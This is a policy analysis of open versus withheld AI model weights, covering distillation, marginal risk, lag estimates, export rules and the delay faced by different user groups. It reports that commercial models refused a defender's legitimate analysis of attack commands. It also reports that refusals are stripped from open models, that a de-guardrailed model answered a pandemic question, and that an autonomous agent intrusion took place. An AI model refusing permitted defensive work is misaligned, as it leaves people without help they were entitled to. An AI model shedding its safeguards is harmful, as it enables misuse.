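Imitation had stopped helping by the preference stage. When Ai2 trained a 7-billion-weight version further on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Ai2 suspects that these answers were worse than the ones the model had already learned from. When Ai2 instead paired each answer with a much weaker one and trained the model to prefer the better of the two, the average rose to 72.9.

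Reinforcement learning then raised the 32-billion-weight model above Qwen3 32B, one of its teachers, on some tasks. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, it scored 66.2% after the worked examples, 70.7% after preference training and 78.1% after the extended reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, compared with 70.9% for Qwen3 32B. On the instruction-following test IFBench, Olmo rose from 37.0% to 68.1%, while Qwen3 32B scored 37.3%. Olmo's GPQA score barely changed and stayed about ten points below Qwen's. These results suggest that the model got most of its mathematical ability from imitation, and that reinforcement learning added most where software could check the answers.

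### Training without a strong teacher

Large models can learn to reason without a teacher's worked examples. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its own base model, using only problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as the finished R1's. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also learned to reason without an outside teacher.

Small models do much worse without a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%, against 55.5% for the student of the same size. DeepSeek chose that model because Alibaba had released it before o1, so it had presumably not been trained on a reasoning model's output. The student started from a newer Qwen model, which accounts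 for some of the difference.

Even reinforcement learning from a base model can depend on earlier training on other models' outputs. Ai2 trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo this way and came close to an earlier project's results with a 32-billion-weight model. But Olmo's base model had already been trained on other models' reasoning during midtraining. An early base model trained on too little of this reasoning kept giving short answers throughout reinforcement learning and didn't learn to check its work or backtrack from mistakes.

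A follower without a strong teacher would therefore have to train its own large reasoning model first, which it could then use to teach smaller ones, as DeepSeek did. This is feasible for Microsoft or DeepSeek but would be much harder for Ai2, which trained Olmo 3 Think 32B in about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips. Only about nine of those days went to post-training, and the schedule did not include any substantial new research. Producing two million reasoning examples from its own models or from people would have made Ai2's schedule far longer.

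However, teachers don't always have to be stronger models. For exercises on long documents, Ai2 tried several open and closed models and chose its own OLMo 2 32B. One teacher can also replace another. A public mathematics data set had licence restrictions because it was generated with Meta's Llama models, so Ai2 recreated it with Qwen3. In short tests, the original raised MATH scores by 16.0 points and the recreation by 18.5, though the recreation was also larger. A recreated programming data set at first raised scores by only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

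Olmo 3's main teacher models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, are all available for download, so closed providers could not cut off access to them by restricting their own services. Such restrictions could only stop later projects from training on the outputs of better closed models.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but says these companies broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

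The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The site concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

The amount allegedly collected differed greatly between the companies. The table combines the counts in *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* with Ho's rough assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange.

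| Company | Alleged exchanges | Implied tokens | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, tool use and coding |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents and their tools |

MiniMax's total would be larger than Olmo 3's entire midtraining set. DeepSeek's would be less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so Claude's answers can hardly explain much of DeepSeek's progress. That doesn't settle OpenAI's complaint, which is about other models. Some analysts look for words that one model overuses and another may have picked up. Ho notes that their results could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give this.

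There are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of the Chinese laboratories' progress. DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoned well without worked examples from a teacher model. The number of alleged exchanges also doesn't match the companies' success. MiniMax had by far the most, but the open-weight models closest to the frontier in 2026 came mainly from Moonshot and Z.ai, and Anthropic's accusation didn't name Z.ai. Open-weight models also didn't fall further behind after February, since Raschka measured a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November than for Kimi K3 in the summer. None of this is conclusive, because outsiders can't tell how much collection went undetected or whether it continued.

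Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks constant distillation from the best closed models probably accounts for much of open developers' ability to keep up. But he expects distillation to matter less as post-training comes to depend more on a model's own experience than on copying the smartest teacher. Cloutier and colleagues also treat distillation as one of several ways of catching up. The evidence from R1 and Olmo 3 best supports this middle position. A teacher model saves a great deal of early work, but the student still needs a good base model and its own reinforcement learning.

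### Selling, restricting or keeping a model internal

| Policy | What rivals can still use | Likely effect on a well-funded follower |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights but sell access | The model's answers, and the knowledge that its abilities are possible | A lag like those of 2026, mostly three to seven months |
| Also limit access to selected customers | The knowledge that its abilities are possible, and other developers' models as teachers | Perhaps three to six months more if no comparable teacher is available, and little more if one is |
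| Keep the model internal | Other developers' models, and whatever the developer announces or leaks | The same loss of a teacher, plus extra time if rivals don't realise what is possible |

The extra months in the second row depend on what competitors sell, because a developer that withholds its own model's outputs can't stop rivals from training on those of a competitor's model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 that same month, with nearly the same score on cybersecurity tests.

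The same problem arises when a developer restricts its best model but sells a smaller one distilled from it, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Fable 5. If the smaller model keeps most of the original's ability, as GPT-5-mini seems to for many everyday questions, rivals can copy much of that ability from the smaller model. The restriction then mainly protects the abilities the smaller model lacks.

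Keeping a model internal could delay rivals further if they don't know it exists, perhaps by six months in the case of GPT-3, by Cottier's estimate. The extra delay would probably be shorter now, since every major laboratory expects further progress and looks for it. Internal use also gives up the most, because customers get no benefit from the model and outside researchers can't test it unless the developer gives them access.

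## What does withholding add when similar open weights already exist?

In December 2026, a laboratory that withheld its weights could expect the public to have a downloadable model of the same general ability about three months later, because a Chinese open-weight model was only that far behind. The delay would still be about three months if every American developer withheld its weights, and about six months if only the Chinese developers did. A longer delay would require companies in both countries to stop publishing weights, and no law or agreement obliges them to.

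Everyone would still keep the weights that are already public and could train them further. A US rule on computing chips from November 2026 is the policy most likely to lengthen the wait in practice, because it may slow the next Chinese models.

### Marginal risk

Whether publishing a model does harm depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk an open model adds compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another baseline that the analyst states. For example, an open model that only repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds no marginal risk compared with web search.

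Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The central step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They conclude only that those six studies can't show on their own that open models made things worse, not that the studies were wrong.

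Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two examples. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded in using open models maliciously for this. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models could run on a phone, and there were already documented victims.

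Kapoor and colleagues' February 2024 conclusion about software flaws no longer holds, because the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build working attacks unaided. They had assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Their method still applies, but the baseline now includes GLM-5.3, so another open model with the same hacking skill would add much less risk than GLM-5.3 did.

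Demonstrations of dangerous answers often lack a baseline comparison. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes one by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that people can remove a model's refusals. Establishing a marginal risk would also require knowing whether the answer was correct and whether it helped more than a search engine would have.

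Judging each release by what it adds can also mislead. Suppose the best open model scores 100 on some test, and five developers in turn each publish a model four points better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release added little, but the public ends up with a model 20 points better. Marginal risk is therefore a good guide for a developer deciding alone, but less useful to a government whose decision covers all five. Kapoor and colleagues don't present marginal risk as a complete method for deciding on releases. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, cover dangers nobody has thought of, or solve coordination problems between developers.

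### The fastest route sets the date

The same reasoning works for time. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model and keeps the weights. Leaving set-up time aside, the public waits for

*T* = min(*T*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ, *T* for a replica, *T* for a leak),

where the three times run until a rival publishes an equally good model, a team finishes a from-scratch replica, or somebody leaks the original weights. Blocking one of these routes helps only if it would have been the fastest, and only until the next one delivers.

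Suppose one rival would publish a model matching the withheld one after three months, another rival after six, and a team working from public data after 22. Stopping only the slower rival from publishing adds no delay, stopping only the faster one adds three months, and stopping both adds 19.

Nobody knows the dates in advance, so stopping the slower rival has some value because it might have come first. In Commey's model, if the two rivals would take three and six months on average, the first match arrives after two months on average. Stopping the slower rival raises that to three months, and stopping the faster one raises it to six. The model assumes that the routes are independent, but they aren't really. A capability that is hard to copy will delay every rival at once, so the slower rival is less likely to come first by luck and stopping it adds less delay.

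A leak can make withheld weights available much sooner than a rival can release a similar model. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama model and offered the weights to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, dates the leak of those weights to 3 March, a week later. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

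Meta's leak is a precedent mainly for laboratories that give their weights to outsiders. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so a leak would require a break-in or a disloyal employee. Sharing weights with many trusted partners carries the same risk of a leak that Meta faced, even though it may look like a safe compromise between open and closed release.

### How many developers would have to withhold?

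The lags measured in late 2026 give a rough estimate of the wait if each group of developers stopped publishing. The figures for the Chinese and American leaders are Raschka's lags for 3 December. The last figure is the lag of Marin Snowball, the most recent fully open model with a usable estimate.

| Who stops publishing weights | Where the first open match comes from | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
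| One American laboratory | Chinese companies (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| All Chinese companies, but no American ones | American companies (Amazon Ergo) | 6 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | Companies elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, or fully open projects | More than 6 months; nobody has measured it |
| Every large developer in the world | Fully open projects (Marin Snowball) | About 22 months, with a range of 19 to 26 |

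These figures measure past lags in general ability on public tests, so open models could take longer to match a new closed model. The six-month figure is also recent, since Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. A week earlier, the American lag was probably longer.

Withholding American weights adds no delay as long as Moonshot and its Chinese competitors keep publishing better models. It could still do harm. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China's progress, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That shift has already gone far on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Mozilla found that eight of the service's ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

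The weakest assumption behind the table is that each group's progress is independent of the others'. Fully open projects such as Olmo use open-weight models as teachers, so their lag would have been longer without those models. Losing the models would probably delay a small team by more than the three to six months estimated for a well-funded follower.

That loss would build up slowly, as Ai2's free teacher models fell behind the frontier. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Ai2 could still use the models it has already downloaded, and it could pay for answers from newer closed ones.

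Published training methods might also become scarcer. Björkegren recounts that from GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their training procedures secret as well as their weights. If Chinese companies did the same, American open-weight developers would lose a source of ideas, and the six-month wait would get longer.

Some effects would shorten the delay. Businesses that insist on running a model on their own machines would have to turn to developers that still published weights, and those developers would gain customers and money. Meta also plans to release the weights of a new model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to MacCarthy. If that model is better than Ergo, the wait without Chinese releases would be shorter than six months.

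### Published weights set a floor

Nobody can recall published weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia, Google, Meta and many other companies also signed, warns policymakers against prohibiting open weights but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

The public can already do whatever the best model with published weights allows. Since 4 November 2026, that model has been Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law passed in December could stop Moonshot's next release or make K3.1 Pro harder to find, but it could not take the model away from people who had saved it. It could only affect capabilities beyond K3.1 Pro's, including any that closed laboratories add later. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Progress Index.

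The capability available from open weights can also rise without a new release from a large developer, because anyone with the weights can continue the training. Someone who downloads Moonshot's first Kimi K2 model gets the benefit of more training compute than Marin used to pretrain its 535-billion-weight model, for free. Further post-training takes much less compute than that pretraining.

DeepSeek's Qwen students and Olmo 3.1 showed how much existing weights can improve with further training, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is a more recent case. Z.ai released it on 23 November 2026, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion weights. If that is right, the existing model had a lot of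 room for improvement. Outsiders with the weights of a similar model would find such a gain harder to achieve without Z.ai's data or staff.

Further training could also undo precautions, such as Moonshot's weakening of K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. Restoring that ability is probably harder than removing refusals, which MacCarthy says takes only minutes for some open models. A model that refuses still has the skill, but a weakened model would need examples and practice tasks to relearn it. How much work that would take for K3.1 Pro is unknown.

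The 22-month wait in the table is therefore too long as a forecast for a world where every large developer stopped publishing now. Marin trained Snowball from scratch, but a team that only wanted the most capable model could start from K3.1 Pro. That team might match a modest closed advance within months. Matching a big advance that depended on a larger or better base model would take much longer, because post-training can improve old weights only so much. No experiment has tested how quickly outsiders could improve on the best open weights on their own.

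### The American debate over open weights

Governments could require developers to withhold weights, but until 2026 the United States had decided against restricting open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department saw no need for restrictions at that point (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models, but only if developers had not published them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). In May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

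Closed models proved much easier to control than open ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic switched both models off for customers worldwide because it could not verify users' nationalities in real time. Moonshot could not have switched off the copies of its models on other people's machines.

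The debate about open weights became much more heated in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation into what followed. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

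According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. In public, though, OpenAI signed the July letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, but SmarterX reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open weights models". Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and proposed keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments instead.

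The administration backed off for now. In early August it presented companies with a voluntary framework for reviewing new closed models. The framework expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering extending it to open-weight models. The government had still not published the framework by 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

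Commentators also disagree about how much a ban could achieve. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American users. MacCarthy replies that people need a site like Hugging Face to download the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft to run them, and that American law applies to both.

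MacCarthy's point is strongest for the largest models, which few people can run at home. On Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Without cloud services, many users would be limited to these smaller models. Such a ban would make published weights harder to use, but it wouldn't change when they became public. It would also do little to stop a hostile government or a criminal group with its own servers abroad.

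American courts might also limit such a law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections regardless.

### China and the European Union

Beijing could do more than Washington to lengthen the delay, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. It has not required those companies to withhold weights on safety grounds. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Beijing may still restrict releases for other reasons. An analyst, Bresnick, told Fortune (2026) of early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to block foreigners from the country's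 most advanced models. Because nobody can check the nationality of people who copy a file, such a policy would in practice end open releases of those models.

Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that, though the European Commission can also classify smaller models as having systemic risk.

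A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply with the Act. It advises makers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release. For open-weight models, it emphasizes safeguards and documentation before publication, because developers can't easily monitor how people use the weights afterwards. Mistral reportedly signed the code. Neither the Act nor the code prohibits publishing weights as such.

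There is also no common international standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. All American and Chinese companies would therefore stop releasing weights only if the two governments made a new agreement, or if companies in both countries suddenly changed their business strategy.

### The November chip rule

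The United States is better able to slow the next Chinese models than to restrict existing ones, because training new models takes large numbers of advanced chips. Export controls had for years kept many of Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against such rentals.

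The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced*, 2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

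Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval would grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times anonymously. This is a worst case, since the government may grant some licences. Chinese companies also have an interest in portraying the rule as harmful.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but was already behind schedule. One of the newspaper's sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is the clearest sign so far that such safeguards have slowed a Chinese developer, though it comes from a single unnamed person.

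Lengthening the interval between releases does not delay the public by the same amount. Suppose Moonshot is the only open developer that matters and each of its major models comes out two months behind the closed frontier, as K3.1 Pro did. If closed models improve steadily, the lag then grows by a month every month until Moonshot's next release. For the last column, suppose also that an American open-weight model six months behind the frontier is always available.

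| Time between Moonshot's major releases | Lag just after a release | Lag just before the next one | Average lag | Average lag with an American model always 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 14 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |

Doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag if Moonshot is alone, but only about three weeks if American companies keep publishing. The true numbers will differ. Moonshot and its Chinese competitors also release updates between major models, which keeps the lag from climbing so far. But the rule applies to all of these companies, and a shortage of chips could make their models weaker as well as less frequent. If every new Chinese model came out more than six months behind the frontier, the wait would settle at about six months, and its length would start to depend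 on whether Amazon and Meta chose to publish.

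## Who is delayed, and who is not?

Withholding a model's weights delays some people much more than others. States and well-funded criminal groups are probably delayed least, because they can steal a model, build one or run a large open-weight one. Small security teams have fewer options, and casual misusers mostly depend on what other people make easy to use.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and defenders wait 1.43 years. Both figures are assumptions rather than measurements. The real gap is probably smaller, because both groups can get a new open-weight model on the same day. Any remaining gap comes from differences in hardware, money and skill.

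### A separate wait for each group

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute when a laboratory withholds its model. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. Opportunistic adversaries are casual misusers, whose numbers grow when a capable model becomes easy to get.

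Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year. This rate is the sum of the rates for the group's separate routes. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose rival developers' releases give everyone a rate of 0.70, and adversaries can also steal models at a rate of 0.25. Defenders then have a total rate of 0.70 and adversaries 0.95, as in Commey's baseline.

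| Time since the model was ready | Adversaries still without a substitute | Defenders still without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 73% | 79% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |

If the laboratory had published the weights and everyone could use them at once, no one would have been delayed. After a year, an additional 39% of all adversaries and 50% of all defenders would therefore have had the capability.

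The same rates show how much more time adversaries spend with the capability. Access that starts after *T* years and lasts indefinitely is worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ years, where ρ is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. Averaging over all possible waits gives

discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

At a discount rate of 5%, this comes to 19.00 years for adversaries and 18.67 for defenders, so withholding gives adversaries a third of a year more. At Commey's baseline discount rate of 35%, the difference falls to 0.18 years, or about two months. The group with the higher λ gets more years at any discount rate.

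### When one release reaches everyone

Commey assumes that the two groups find their substitutes independently, in which case adversaries are first 58% of the time and defenders 42%. But if both groups are waiting for the same public release and only adversaries can steal a model, as in the example above, adversaries are first 26% of the time, and both groups get the model on the same day the other 74%. The average waits are the same in both cases.

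Open-weight models also arrive faster than these rates imply. If matching releases came after four months on average, in line with the lags measured in 2026, their rate would be 3 a year instead of 0.70. With the same chance of theft, adversaries would wait 3.7 months on average and defenders 4.0. The gap would shrink from four and a half months to about nine days.

Constant rates are another weakness because they make a substitute as likely to arrive in the first week as in the tenth month. That may be reasonable for theft, but a team that starts retraining a model from scratch has almost no chance of succeeding in the first three months, while a rival that started earlier might finish in the first week.

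The delay model also treats access as all or nothing. Many defenders can use a closed AI model from its launch, so the 1.43-year wait doesn't apply to their ordinary work. The estimate fits better when a provider limits an AI model to selected partners, or when the AI model refuses the task.

Commey recounts that after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. They finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. GLM-5.2 had been out only since 13 June, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The case shows that a defender with access to a closed model can still need open weights, but nobody knows how often this happens.

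### Why casual misusers wait longest

Casual misusers can't train a large model, break into a laboratory or run thousands of fraudulent accounts. Commey therefore sets this group's rate of finding a substitute close to zero, so releasing the weights at any date would give the group almost the full benefit of the model. Withholding is most useful against this group.

One of the main worries about biological weapons concerns people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* describes Anthropic's concern about Claude Opus 4. The company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help such people make and use these weapons. A state weapons programme already has experts, so it would gain less from the same advice.

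But a rate close to zero is too low once other developers publish weights. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with people who lack that skill. After that, a casual misuser needs only a suitable computer or a hosting company that does little to vet its customers. The misuser's delay is then the time open-weight models take to catch up with the withheld model, plus the time someone takes to make one easy to use.

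Closed models don't completely shut out casual misusers either. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) argues that a closed model with a simple interface can reach more people, including those who mean harm, than an open-weight model that is hard to run. Its example is the man who used ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025. Commey's baseline puts casual misuse under controlled access at 4% of its level after a minimally restricted release. That figure is also an assumption, and a weakly defended hosted model could allow much more misuse.

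### Who can run the weights?

People who can download a model can't always use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) divides practical access into resources (such as chips), technical usability, and usefulness for the person's purpose. If any one of these is inadequate, a person may be unable to use a public model.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). *Serve Kimi-K3 on your own GPUs* reports that the weights barely fit on a top-end machine with eight graphics processors, leaving no memory to spare for long documents. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends at least 64 chips.

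Few small organisations own such machines, but many can rent them or pay a hosting company for each use. DigitalOcean, which rents out computing power, writes that many hosting companies don't store users' data. This suits criminals as well as security firms with confidential code.

Renting can be cheap. Commey cites AISI's estimates, based on advertised prices, that a long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. An organised criminal group could easily afford that. These prices leave out staff and the work of choosing and reaching a target.

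### How far behind are home computers?

People who want to run a model at home have to use a smaller one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models for a single gaming card were behind the frontier by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. A top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 at the time.

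A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI assumed that users would compress each weight to about half a byte. A model with 27 billion weights would then need 13.6 gibibytes (GiB) for the weights, 6.6 GiB for the text it is working on, and 2 GiB for other software. The total of 22.2 GiB just fits on the older RTX 4090, which has 22.4 GiB. The RTX 5090 could hold a model with about 40 billion weights.

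Results from newer small models broadly support a lag of less than a year. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index in April 2026. That matched the score of GPT-5, then eight months old, on its medium setting, though GPT-5 scores higher on its top setting.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released that August, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind the 753-billion-weight GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) had forecast that it would take about 18 months for one RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2. On this index, that almost happened within two months of GLM-5.2's release. GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months on SemiAnalysis' tests, so a small model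 as good as GLM-5.2 would be about eight months behind GPT-5.2.

But these tests probably overstate small models' abilities. Qwen 3.8 27B scores 90.5% on the science questions of GPQA, the same as the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 scored in April, so GPQA doesn't distinguish between them. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* also reports a score of 79.8% on version 2.1 of the command-line test Terminal-Bench, but only 5.6% on the much harder version 4.1. Larger models presumably lose points on the new version too, so the drop doesn't measure the gap between small and large models, but it does show that the old scores are a poor guide to performance on difficult tasks. For long attacks on computer networks, home users may well be more than a year behind.

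Running the model well is also harder than fitting it on a graphics card. Qwen 3.8 27B compresses to about 17 gigabytes, but Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that software bottlenecks could limit its performance. An agent that works through many files needs extra memory and quick responses.

An expensive laptop can hold larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) looked for the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. These scores are for full-precision versions, and the compressed copies that run on a laptop usually do slightly worse.

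Some engineers have gone further by keeping most of a model outside the graphics card. In December 2026 Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion weights, with a single RTX 4090. *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (Local Model Watch, 2026) reports that the system also used a server processor and 468 GiB of ordinary memory, about seven times as much as the PC in Tom's Hardware's tests. The system generated about 43 tokens per second on short tasks, fast enough for one user. A small company could afford such a machine, but it isn't an ordinary gaming PC, and memory became much more expensive in 2026 (ModemGuides, 2026).

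Putting the hardware together with the lags of open-weight models gives a rough wait for each group. Nobody has measured these waits directly.

| Group | Likely route to a substitute | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|
| State agency or large competitor | Theft, its own model, or a large open-weight model | From none to 3–7 months |
| Organised criminals | A large open-weight model on rented machines | 3–7 months, plus set-up |
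| Small defenders | The closed model for work the provider allows; a hosted open-weight model for the rest | None for permitted work; otherwise 3–7 months, plus set-up |
| Casual misusers | A hosted open-weight model, or a small one at home | 3–7 months if someone makes a large model easy to use; 6–12 months or more at home |

Withholding weights causes only part of the delay for people who run models on their home computers. A gaming PC couldn't run a trillion-parameter model even if the laboratory published it. Publishing the weights would still help the PC's owner indirectly, because hosting companies could offer the model and other developers could use it to train smaller ones.

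### Can selected defenders finish first?

A laboratory can give a model to selected defenders before publishing the weights. The defenders gain a head start only if they deploy their protections before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate μ, so that their average deployment time is 1/μ. The chance that they finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*)d*t*, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results until the public release at time τ gives

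chance of finishing first = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With an average deployment time of six months, μ is 2. If λ is 0.95 and the laboratory publishes after four months, the chance is 2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−0.98)), or about 42%.

| Average deployment time | 2-month window | 4-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| 6 months | 26% | 42% | 64% |
| 12 months | 14% | 25% | 44% |

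Starting from the 42% case, working twice as fast helps defenders about as much as having three times as long. A four-month window limits defenders more than adversaries do. Even if no adversary found a substitute in that time, defenders' chance of finishing in time would rise only from 42% to 49%, because about half of them would still be working. If adversaries needed only four months on average, the chance would fall from 42% to 32%.

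These percentages describe one typical deployment. Commey leaves out fixes that fail and partners that leak the model. A large company's fixes do little for a hospital that runs different software, so a laboratory would need to know how much of the exposed software its partners cover.

### What could change the ranking of policies?

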